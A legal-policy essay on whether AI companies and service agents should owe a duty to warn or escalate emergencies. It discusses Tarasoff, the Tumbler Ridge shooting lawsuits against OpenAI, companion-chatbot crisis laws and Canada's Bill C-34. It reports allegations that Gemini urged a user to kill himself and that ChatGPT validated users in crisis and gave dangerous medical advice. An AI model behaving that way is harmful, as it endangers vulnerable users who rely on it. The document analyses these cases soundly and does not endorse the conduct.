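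*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a way to address the problem of many hands. Courts would examine the log of what the human and the AI agent each did to determine who controlled each step, what the human had authorised, and where the agent departed from it. If the human set a goal and the agent chose the means, courts would use rules like those for independent contractors. If the human followed the agent's recommendations, the rules on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation would be more relevant.

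The second category fits a reviewer who relies on nH Predict, if the plaintiffs describe it accurately. A log would record what the program recommended, how long the reviewer looked at the file and how often anyone disagreed with the program. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs have spent three years trying to reconstruct roughly this information from documents.

The proposal is less helpful when an agent fails to escalate. Yao's examples involve agents that went beyond their instructions, such as one that committed its user to a $31,000 conference sponsorship. The claims agent that ignores chest pain while processing an appeal has stayed within its instructions. A court would need a rule that noticing urgency is part of the task before it could find that the agent departed from what it was authorised to do. The urgent-claim regulation comes close to supplying that rule for employer plans.

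### Does a human reviewer help?

Legislators have mostly responded to the lawsuits by requiring that a clinician make the decision. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It lets insurers use AI to review requests for care, but only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must also use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about groups. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

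Medicare has comparable rules. When a Medicare Advantage plan refuses coverage on medical grounds, a physician or other appropriate professional must review the refusal, and the plan must consider the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In 2024 CMS told plans that they could use algorithms as an aid, but could not end post-acute care solely because an algorithm had predicted how long the patient would need it. If UnitedHealth and Humana used nH Predict as the plaintiffs allege, they would have broken this rule.

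State laws generally cannot control Medicare Advantage decisions, for the reasons the Minnesota judge gave. ERISA also shields plans that employers fund themselves from these laws, and such plans cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. If the couple belonged to such a plan, SB 1120 would not protect them even if they lived in California.

A more basic problem is that the reviewer may not review anything. California law required a licensed professional to make these decisions well before SB 1120, and the plaintiffs who sued Cigna in 2023 rely on that older provision. They allege that Cigna's licensed doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. Denials made this way would satisfy a law that requires only a doctor's approval.

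A doctor who spends only seconds on each file is therefore a weak safeguard. The doctor might catch a glaring error, such as a refusal meant for another patient, but cannot weigh a medical history without reading it. Such a brief review may even do harm, because it lets the company tell patients and courts that a physician decided. Arizona's law goes further and requires the medical director to exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, but a regulator would still have to check whether the director complies.

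Having doctors properly review refusals is expensive. At five minutes each, 300,000 refusals would take 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for two months. Legislators who want proper review could set a minimum time per file, but a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. A regulator would learn more by secretly adding files with serious errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would show whether a quick reviewer is careless or experienced.

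Clinician-review laws apply only when an insurer refuses, delays or changes care for medical reasons, so neither more time nor better testing of refusals would help the husband much. An agent that files the appeal and overlooks the chest pain makes no medical decision, so no file reaches a doctor. The older regulation is more useful for that message because it requires an individual to judge whether the claim is urgent. An insurer could follow it by letting the agent mark claims as urgent on its own, but requiring an employee to look at any message that mentions a symptom before it enters the ordinary queue. The employee would need an average knowledge of health and enough time to read the message, but not a medical licence.

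## The case for a company duty to warn

A duty to warn can protect people who have never dealt with the company and may not know they are in danger, whereas the rules on urgent claims protect an insurer's own customers. American courts first imposed a duty to warn on psychotherapists. Survivors of a Canadian school shooting and relatives of the dead now want a court to impose a similar duty on OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

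### Tatiana Tarasoff

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. His doctors decided he should be confined and notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police held him briefly, found him rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her soon afterwards.

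Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect people endangered by their patients. The duty begins when a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can therefore be liable for carelessly overlooking the danger, as well as for recognising it and doing nothing. Depending on the case, reasonable care may require more than a warning.

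The decision is an exception to the common-law rule. The therapist was a stranger to Tarasoff, and knowing about the threat would not by itself have created a duty to her. The duty arose from the therapist's relationship with Poddar, who posed the danger.

The *Tarasoff* duty also conflicts with therapists' duty to keep patients' secrets, which professional ethics impose and the law of evidence protects in court. *Tarasoff* requires therapists to break that confidence when someone's life is at risk, but Lior notes that it gives them no clear guidance on when protection should outweigh privacy. Many mental health professionals worried about how far the duty would extend. California codified the duty in 1985. Under the current version of the statute, a therapist can fulfil it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police, so Poddar's doctors, who notified only the police,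 would not have fulfilled it in this way.

Most states have followed California. Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect, and 17 with a permissive one, which lets therapists disclose a threat but doesn't require it. Four states have neither. These counts show that legislators and judges found the idea persuasive, but they don't show that it prevents killings.

### Lior's proposal

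Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, argues that AI companies are in a similar position to Poddar's therapist. Users tell chatbots about violent thoughts and mental health problems, and most companies already have systems that detect alarming conversations. A company that learns of a serious threat has special knowledge and can alert someone. A duty to warn would also let courts ask an ordinary negligence question about what the company knew and did, and partly avoid the dispute over whether a chatbot is a "product" with a defect.

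She thinks the duty may even be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because companies have weaker obligations of confidentiality. Their obligations are weaker, but users lose about as much as patients do when a confidence is broken. Someone who confides in a chatbot may expect as much privacy as a patient does, and may stop confiding if the company could call the police.

Under American privacy law, technology companies generally may not reveal users' private conversations without a judge's permission, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprint of a New York Times article. AI companies are therefore in roughly the same position as therapists in the 17 states that permit warnings but don't require them. Lior's proposal would require AI companies to warn, as 29 states already require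 of therapists.

Lior acknowledges several difficulties. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and the employees who review flagged conversations are usually not clinicians. Poddar named his victim, but many users write about violence without mentioning anyone in particular, so the company may not know whom to warn. A therapist has dozens of patients, but a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write fiction or vent. Companies might also monitor less to know less, although she expects courts to reject wilful blindness.

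Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, proposes a narrow duty that applies only when an AI system has flagged a user's behaviour and humans have reviewed it. The duty could begin with the most serious and credible threats. Human review means that software does not have to predict violence alone, but the duty still relies on the reviewers' judgement.

People who have done this work disagree about who should decide which threats are credible. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that the police should. He wants companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do about transactions that may be linked to crime. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, sees an ethical obligation to act but opposes a legal one. He fears that a legal duty to report would make companies agents of the government and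 their investigations unconstitutional searches. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned that a flood of reports could overwhelm the police.

Under Marple's proposal, a company would send the police many weak reports and let them investigate, while under Lior's it would send fewer and be held responsible for the ones it withheld. Lior's seems to fit a negligence suit better, because a court can examine a decision that identifiable people made about one account.

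### The account OpenAI banned

OpenAI has confirmed the outline of events before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, its automated system detected a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, whose conversations concerned gun violence, according to press reports. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

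OpenAI had set up an internal channel to alert its investigators to worrying activity after an earlier failure. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the company learned only afterwards that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives five days before the attack. The monitoring did catch Van Rootselaar's account, so the dispute is mainly about what people at the company decided next.

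On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

O'Leary's letter of 26 February described a looser standard for referrals. OpenAI now takes into account that someone planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing in a conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. Sam Altman, its chief executive,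 later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

The letter does not say exactly when the standard changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which could mean before the shooting. Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer. The date could matter in court, because American judges generally do not let plaintiffs prove carelessness by pointing to improvements a defendant made after an injury. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before February, the plaintiffs could ask why nobody applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned.

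Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, complained that the letter lacked a detailed plan, and he did not rule out legislation. In March he announced that OpenAI would check its older flagged cases against the new standard, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to the technology news site BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

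The internal debate is much less certain, and no court has tested the allegations about it. The plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI reviewers thought Van Rootselaar was likely to hurt someone badly and advised telling Canadian authorities. British Columbia's government alleges that the company's leaders rejected that advice. OpenAI acknowledges that it considered a referral but maintains that the account did not meet its threshold.

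OpenAI may have applied its threshold correctly. The shooting happened about eight months after the ban, so an attack was probably not "imminent" in June 2025 in any ordinary sense. OpenAI would have a harder time showing that the threshold itself was reasonable, because *Tarasoff* requires a serious danger of violence, and a danger can be serious without being immediate. But the longer the delay between a warning and an attack, the harder it is to show that the warning would have prevented the attack. British Columbia claims that one call to the RCMP, Canada's federal police, could have prevented the shooting, though the police in *Tarasoff* released Poddar after being warned about him.

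### Forty-one lawsuits

Families filed the first federal lawsuits in San Francisco in April 2026, accusing OpenAI of negligence for not reporting the account (Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026)). In September another 30 plaintiffs, including survivors, brought the number of claims to 37. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. The province sued on 21 September, and the local school district sued too. By November OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits.

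OpenAI first tried to move the litigation to Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes motions in which the company argued that the shooting involves British Columbia's police, schools, firearms rules and mental health services, and that the witnesses and records are there. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California. The province's attorney general gave a similar reason for suing in the United States, which is that the decision not to report was made there.

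Both sides have good arguments, because the evidence about what the police would have done with a report is in Canada, while the evidence about why they never got one is in California. The choice of court could also affect the damages. The individual plaintiffs argue that British Columbia's wrongful death rules would let some families recover little beyond funeral costs. A Canadian court also wouldn't have to follow *Tarasoff*.

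In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits on further grounds and denied any duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, had relied on *Tarasoff*, arguing that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for Van Rootselaar and some other users. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

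That answer is correct but may not be enough. The court in *Tarasoff* created the duty nine years before California had a statute about it, and judges can recognise new special relationships, but Stacey still has to show why they should recognise this one. A therapist examines a patient and takes responsibility for treatment, whereas OpenAI offers a general-purpose service to anyone who opens an account. The human review helps Stacey more than the comparison with therapy does, because people at the company studied this particular user. He may also have to show that the victims were identifiable, which depends on what the user wrote.

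OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. This is a natural defence to a complaint about what ChatGPT wrote, but it seems much less relevant to the complaint that employees who had read the conversations should have called the police.

On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had wanted to keep secret, with advice about weapons and explosives redacted. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives 8 December as the release date. Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, AI companies will find it harder to cite that law as a reason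 for not reporting a threat. As of 5 December, Corley had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty to warn, or where the cases should be heard.

### Failing to warn and doing harm

A plaintiff who sues over a chatbot's dangerous advice does not need a new duty to rescue, because giving such advice is a harmful act, like giving false information, as Air Canada's chatbot did. The plaintiff may still lose if a court finds that the advice did not cause the injury or that the First Amendment protects it.

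Many of the lawsuits combine both kinds of complaint.

| Lawsuit | Alleged failure to act | Alleged harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI did not tell the police about an account it had reviewed and banned | ChatGPT validated users in crisis and produced prohibited content |
| *Gavalas v. Google* | Google left an account open after flagging it 38 times | Gemini encouraged the user to kill himself |
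| A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI | Not the main complaint | ChatGPT gave medical advice that delayed his care |

In the simplest of the suits, the pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he sued in a California state court. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT not only overlooked an emergency but also gave him a reason to stay at home, as a claims agent would if it told the couple to wait for a decision.

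*Gavalas* concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in October 2025. His father's complaint, filed in March 2026, alleges that Jonathan had formed a romantic relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot, and that Gemini urged him to die so that they could "be together". According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but Google never restricted it, even after he uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying.

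The father claims defective design, failure to warn and negligence. In product liability, "failure to warn" means that a company didn't tell users about the dangers of its product, not that it failed to alert someone to a particular threat, as in *Tarasoff*. Lior argues that the flags could support a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*, under which Google might have restricted the account or alerted the authorities. Since Gavalas was a danger mainly to himself, she suggests that adult users could name an emergency contact in advance.

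Her narrower proposal might not cover the case, though, because it requires human review, and 38 automated flags do not show that any employee looked at the account. A company that flags users and assigns nobody to read the flags would escape the duty more easily than OpenAI, which had people review Van Rootselaar's account. The duty would work better if it also applied when a company receives repeated flags about one user and fails to review them. The phrase "should determine" in *Tarasoff* already suggests this extension.

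Another complaint against OpenAI is more like the original case. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes its allegations that the company had information about a user and "chose not to intervene", and that GPT-4o's design created a foreseeable risk of harmful conduct towards identifiable people. Because this plaintiff, too, challenges the product's design, a court could decide the case without saying much about the duty to warn.

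The same is true of most of this litigation. Before the September suits over Tumbler Ridge, people had filed more than 30 cases against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms to or by chatbot users, according to NPR's count in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In mid-October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI within a day of five new private suits. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states mainly accuse the company of calling harmful products safe. Even a victory for the Tumbler Ridge families might rest on ChatGPT's replies, which Corley called a central issue in the cases. People who saw only a headline about such a verdict could easily think that AI companies now have a duty to call the police, even though the jury had based its decision on what ChatGPT said.

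### Companies that know the customer's address

Zadig told the New York Times that judging a threat involves researching where the user lives, what they have posted before and whether they have the means to carry it out. A chatbot company may have little more than an email address, but a gas supplier knows where its customer lives, and a health insurer usually knows the names and dates of birth of everyone on the policy. Companies like these could send help to the right place much faster.

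The three messages also avoid some of Lior's difficulties. The pain, the fever and the smell of gas are already present, and the agent can ask about them, so nobody has to predict what a dangerous person will do. The people in danger are easy to identify. A mistake would often do less harm too. Sending a gas engineer unnecessarily is a nuisance, but it is less likely to frighten or hurt anyone than sending armed police.

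But two of the messages involve nobody who needs the kind of warning at issue in *Tarasoff*. Tatiana Tarasoff did not know about Poddar's threat, whereas the woman knows that her husband has chest pain and the parent knows that the baby will not wake properly. They may not know how serious these symptoms are, so they need advice more than they need the company to notify a third person. The gas message is closer to *Tarasoff* if the customer lives in a block of flats, since the neighbours may be in danger without having smelled anything. In Britain, the supplier's existing duty to report the leak covers this.

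A real threat of violence could still reach a service agent. Suppose a man asks the gas supplier's agent to close the account at his former wife's house, because she will be dead by the weekend. A court that followed *Tarasoff* closely might find that the supplier had no special relationship with the man, because it is not his therapist. But if the account is in the woman's name, the supplier has a contract with her and probably has her phone number, so she could rely on its relationship with her instead. In the Texas decision about the roadside photographs, the court stressed that the customers could judge the danger better than the insurer could. That decision would be a weaker obstacle than usual here, because the supplier knows about the threat and the woman may not.

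This seems like a good case for a duty. The victim is identifiable, the threat is explicit, and a phone call takes little effort. A rule would be hard to defend if it required a therapist to warn her but allowed a company that has her number to close the account and do nothing.

Lior's point about confidentiality applies less well to health companies. HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, binds health insurers and most clinics, so they resemble therapists more than chatbot companies. HIPAA permits disclosures to prevent a serious and imminent threat, but an insurer would need to decide in advance who may make them. Having a customer's contact details also creates a risk. If a woman tells an agent that her husband is violent, a text message to her emergency contact might go to him.

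The developer and the deployer may also hold different parts of the information. OpenAI ran both the model and the service that Van Rootselaar used, but a gas supplier might build its agent on another company's model. The developer's safety system might then flag a customer's threat without knowing who wrote it, while the supplier would know the customer but never see the flag. A duty on the developer alone would produce a report with no name or address. A law would be more useful if it required the developer to pass the flag to the supplier, and the supplier to have an employee who can act on it.

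The requirement of human review is also a bigger problem for these companies than for OpenAI. OpenAI had a team of investigators, but an insurer's agent may process an appeal without any employee seeing it. Under Lior's narrow duty, the insurer would then owe the husband nothing, however plainly his wife described his chest pain. To help him, the law would also have to require the agent to pass such messages to an employee.

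## The case for fixed escalation rules

Under a duty to warn, an AI company finds out whether its response was reasonable only when a court rules on it, possibly years later. Some legislators would rather specify in advance which messages require a response and what the response must be. Lawyers call this kind of law a rule, as opposed to a standard such as "reasonable care".

A rule is harder to write than a standard because drafters have to think through cases that have not happened yet, but it is easier to apply. Rules therefore make most sense for situations that recur in much the same form, such as reports of a gas smell, and less sense for threats of violence, which vary much more.

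Rules also suit software because a company can test whether an AI agent follows them more easily than whether it will act "reasonably". Before launch, a gas supplier can send its agent a thousand invented reports of gas leaks and count how often it gives the emergency number. A regulator can run the same test. The supplier also knows what it has to build and roughly what that will cost, which partly answers Schwartz and Appel's complaint about unpredictable liability.

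### Four laws on companion chatbots

New York, California, Washington and Oregon have enacted rules for companion chatbots, AI systems that can keep up something like a friendship or romance with a user. New York's law is in article 47 of its General Business Law. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares the other three states' laws, and *Companion chatbots* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) lists the damages available in California.

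| Law | In force | Trigger | Required response | Reporting | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, article 47 | November 2025 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | None | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | Publish the protocol; from July 2027, send the state a yearly count of referrals | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
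| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders | Refer the user to a crisis service | Publish the protocol and a yearly count of referrals | Private lawsuits under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Suicidal or self-harming thoughts or intent | Refer the user to 988, the national crisis line; intervene further if the user continues | Publish the protocol and a yearly count of referrals | Private lawsuits |

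All four states require nearly the same minimum response, a referral that advises the user to seek help but does not escalate the case. Nobody at the company or the crisis line learns about the user unless the user contacts them. Washington allows a human to make the referral but does not require it. Only Oregon requires more, which is "additional intervention", based on clinical best practices, for a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. As Gluck points out, the law does not define this term, so it could mean anything from a second message to a call to the police.

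The trigger for escalation is also not completely fixed. California requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, and Oregon requires them for detecting such thoughts. Washington requires only "reasonable methods". A company in Washington therefore knows exactly what its chatbot must do once it detects a crisis, but has to guess how well a court will expect it to detect one.

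California has since added a stricter law for users under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who killed himself in 2025, on 10 September 2026. Its crisis provisions take effect in July 2027 and apply when the chatbot's operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI used a similar threshold for police referrals before the Tumbler Ridge shooting and has since loosened it.

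Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is looser. An operator must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. It can always choose the crisis line, but if it knows that the child has died or engaged in serious self-harm, it must also notify a parent, if practicable.

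The option to notify parents sensibly excludes cases where telling the parent would risk serious harm to the child. Any rule about contacting relatives needs an exception like this.

### California's crisis pause

A different California bill, AB 1988, would have required escalation to a human. Assembly Member Gail Pellerin authored the bill, and Didi Hirsch, a mental health charity, sponsored it. It applied to a "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Operators would have had to judge this from context, not keywords alone.

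After the first such statement, the chatbot would have acknowledged the user's distress, given the details of the 988 line, and warned that a second within 72 hours would trigger a pause. After the second, it would have stopped conversing and shown only a message encouraging the user to talk to someone. The pause would have lasted until a human moderator had read the exchange in context, decided what to do under the company's published policy, and recorded the reasons. That policy could include closing the account or notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities".

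The bill usefully went further than the enacted laws by covering threats to other people and ensuring that someone at the company would read the conversation. A law like it would have provided the human review that Lior's narrow duty to warn depends on.

It also had a serious gap because it set no deadline for human review. The original version, shown alongside the amendments in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), set the pause at 20 minutes, but Pellerin replaced that figure with human review in April 2026. A company with two moderators on the night shift could have left a suicidal user looking at the same message until morning. The 72-hour window also meant that someone who wrote on Monday morning about wanting to die, and again on Thursday afternoon, would have received two warnings and no pause.

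It is also unclear whether pausing helps. The bill's findings cite research on crisis counselling, where interruptions and pauses can reduce emotional intensity. But a counsellor stays on the line during a pause, whereas a chatbot that stops conversing may leave the user with nobody to talk to. This is a reason to test pauses before requiring them, and perhaps to connect the user to a crisis line before the chatbot pauses.

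Staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, recommended supporting the bill, according to the board's *Companion Chatbots* (2026). The California Broadband & Video Association opposed it, arguing that its definition of a companion chatbot was too broad and that New York's was better. The definition is broad enough that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it could cover general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

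AB 1988 passed the Assembly and reached the Senate in May 2026. A Senate committee scheduled three hearings in June and cancelled all three at Pellerin's request, the last on 26 June. The bill appears to have died with the 2025–26 session. Adam's Law, which did pass, contains neither the pause nor the human moderator.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), which the Canadian government introduced on 10 June 2026, contains a crisis rule for chatbots. The rule applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone else.

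The chatbot must then interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a law firm's summary, the service must be appropriate, available at that moment, and able to connect the user with a human. A helpline that closes at 6 p.m. would not satisfy the rule at midnight, and neither would another chatbot. The American laws in the table do not require the service to be available at that moment, although the 988 crisis line operates around the clock.

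Under the Canadian bill, the human to whom the chatbot refers users works for a crisis service, not the chatbot company. Nobody at the company has to read the conversation, and the user can ignore the referral. This may be the right design for someone who is suicidal, since a trained counsellor is more useful than a content moderator. It works badly for someone who intends to hurt another person, because that user has little reason to call a helpline and the potential victim gets no warning.

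The bill requires operators to publish a digital safety plan that describes their criteria and processes, "if any", for telling the police about content that suggests a risk of death or serious injury. The plan must also give statistics on these notifications. A company with no process could comply by saying so. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) observes that the bill requires transparency instead of imposing a duty to report, even though the firm thinks the crisis rule is almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. The bill would not have required OpenAI to report the shooter's account.

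Disclosure could still have helped. If OpenAI had published its threshold in early 2025, the Canadian police or a regulator could have objected to the word "imminent" before anyone was hurt. Yearly statistics would also make it possible to compare similar companies. If one referred ten accounts to the police and another referred a thousand, that would suggest at least one had chosen its threshold badly.

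Penalties for breaking the rules could reach C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and fines for offences such as defying the regulator could be higher. A company can defend itself by showing due diligence, so a court or regulator would again have to decide what counts as reasonable care.

Geist (2026) reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the House of Commons heritage committee approved at least 16 hours of hearings on the Safe Social Media Act in early November. By 5 December one day of public testimony remained, and the committee planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. Its reach is much harder to predict, because later regulations will determine how many users a chatbot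 needs before the rules apply and which single-purpose systems are exempt.

### The customer-service exemption

None of these laws would help the people in the three example messages. The most obvious reason is an exemption for customer service bots. California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes "a bot that is used only for customer service, a business' operational purposes" and several other business uses. Adam's Law uses the same definition, as did AB 1988.

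The insurer's claims agent and the gas supplier's agent fit this wording easily. The clinic's triage agent is a less certain fit, since assessing a sick baby is not customer service in the ordinary sense, but the clinic could call it an operational purpose. Oregon's exemption comes closer to naming triage, as it covers software that supports "patient or resident care services in a facility". The clinic is a facility, but a parent typing at home is not in one.

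Washington's exemption is narrower. A customer-service bot loses the exemption if it sustains a relationship across several interactions and produces replies likely to stir the user's emotions. Suppose a widower starts chatting to his gas supplier's agent every evening, and the agent remembers his late wife's name and asks how he is coping. In Washington, the agent might then count as a companion chatbot, however the supplier describes it. In California, the supplier would argue that it still uses the agent only for customer service.

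The exemptions make sense because legislators were worried about emotional dependence on chatbots, which software that moves appointments rarely causes. Removing the exemptions would still not bring the three messages under these laws. The agents would not be companions under the main definitions, unless a court decided that a general-purpose model behind an agent makes it capable of meeting a user's social needs. Even if they were, the trigger is an expression of suicidal thoughts, and the messages are about chest pain, a feverish baby and a smell of gas.

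The exemption matters more when a man writes to the insurer's agent that he can't pay for the treatment it has refused to cover and has decided to end his life. If he typed this into a companion chatbot in California, the operator's protocol would have to refer him to a crisis service. The insurer's agent has no such obligation under SB 243, even if it is built on the same AI model. Such messages are easy to foresee from people who have just lost an appeal over medical care, and a referral costs almost nothing. Legislators could extend the crisis referral requirement to every agent that talks to the public without extending the rules on romance, flattery and time limits.

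### The older rule for gas pipelines

The American pipeline regulation mentioned earlier, section 192.615 of title 49 of the federal code, applies to companies that operate gas pipelines, including the local utilities that deliver gas to homes. These companies must have written procedures for receiving and classifying notices, and for responding promptly and effectively to each type of emergency. The types it names are gas detected inside or near a building, fires, explosions and natural disasters.

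This duty is the same whether a person or an AI agent takes the call. A utility that replaces its call centre with an AI agent still needs a procedure for receiving reports of gas, and the procedure is a poor one if it fails whenever a customer uses the chat window. The regulation can cover chatbots without mentioning them because it defines the duty by the event and the business. The chatbot laws define it by the type of software, so a company's obligations depend on whether its agent is friendly enough to count as a companion.

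Some parts of the regulation assume human staff. Operators must train the appropriate personnel, check that the training works, and review after an emergency whether employees followed the procedures. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents would be testing it on realistic messages before launch and reading its logs after an incident. A regulator could probably specify these equivalents in guidance without new legislation.

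The regulation also has a gap, because the federal duty falls on the pipeline operator, and households in some states buy gas from a retailer that owns no pipes. A retailer's agent could move the Thursday appointment without breaching that duty. Britain's rules avoid this by requiring the supplier to pass the report on.

This approach would be harder to apply to insurers. A gas company has to recognise a few events that customers describe in similar words, whereas a health insurer may hear about any symptom. But insurers covered by the urgent-claim rules already have to apply the prudent layperson standard to requests for cover. A new rule could require them to use the same test to decide when a message needs immediate attention.

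### What a workable rule would specify

An escalation rule needs a trigger, a recipient, a time limit and a record, and probably a safe harbour. The table shows how the first three might look for the example messages, with illustrative time limits.

| | Insurer's claims agent | Clinic's triage agent | Gas supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A current symptom that a prudent layperson would consider an emergency | A sign on a published list, such as a feverish baby who is hard to wake | Any report of a smell of gas |
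| Advice in the same reply | Call an ambulance; do not wait for approval | Call an ambulance | Call the gas emergency line; open windows; leave switches alone |
| Recipient | An employee who can explain or approve cover | The duty nurse | The gas emergency service |
| Time limit for passing it on | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Immediately |

A rule's trigger should state how certain the agent has to be. A rule about gas leaks can cover any report of the smell, because few people mention it for no reason. An insurer's rule about chest pain has to be narrower, because many customers will mention chest pain while discussing last year's bills. Limiting the rule to current symptoms excludes most of these mentions, and the agent can ask when it is unclear whether the symptoms are current. The rule should also cover people other than the customer, such as a husband or baby.

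**Recipient and time limit.** AB 1988 shows why a rule needs both, because a named recipient without a deadline may read the message too late. The time limit should count as met when a person accepts the case, not when the agent forwards it to an inbox. If nobody accepts it in time, the agent should tell the user. The agent should never wait for a handover before advising the user to call an ambulance.

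**Record.** The state laws mostly require operators to count referrals, which is of limited use. A count of 50,000 could mean that many users are in crisis or that the software flags harmless messages such as sad song lyrics, and it doesn't show how many crises the chatbot missed. Adam's Law is more useful for individual cases. It requires an operator to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years once it has notified a parent of a threat or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves. A rule for service agents should require a record of when a message arrived, how the agent classified it, and when a person accepted it. It should also require regular checks of a sample of messages that the agent did not flag, because the record would otherwise omit the emergencies it missed.

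A safe harbour protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions. One mistake it could cover is the false alarm. If an insurer's employee rings a customer about chest pain that turns out to be heartburn, the customer should not be able to sue over the intrusion, provided the company acted in good faith and shared no more than it needed to. This protection is easy to defend, because without it a cautious legal department would advise against escalating. American child-abuse laws protect people who report suspicions in good faith for much the same reason.

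The other mistake is missing an emergency, and protecting companies from liability for it is more controversial. Supporters of fixed rules need some version of this protection, because a company that can follow the rule exactly and still lose a negligence suit must still guess what a court will call reasonable. Adam's Law doesn't offer it, since the law states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not replace them. The common law of undertakings also gives companies an incentive not to scan messages, which a safe harbour could remove.

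But complete immunity would be a mistake, because an insurer whose agent technically complied could ignore any emergency the drafters had not thought of. A better immunity rule would protect a company only while its agent keeps passing a regulator's tests, and would never cover an employee who received a message and did nothing.

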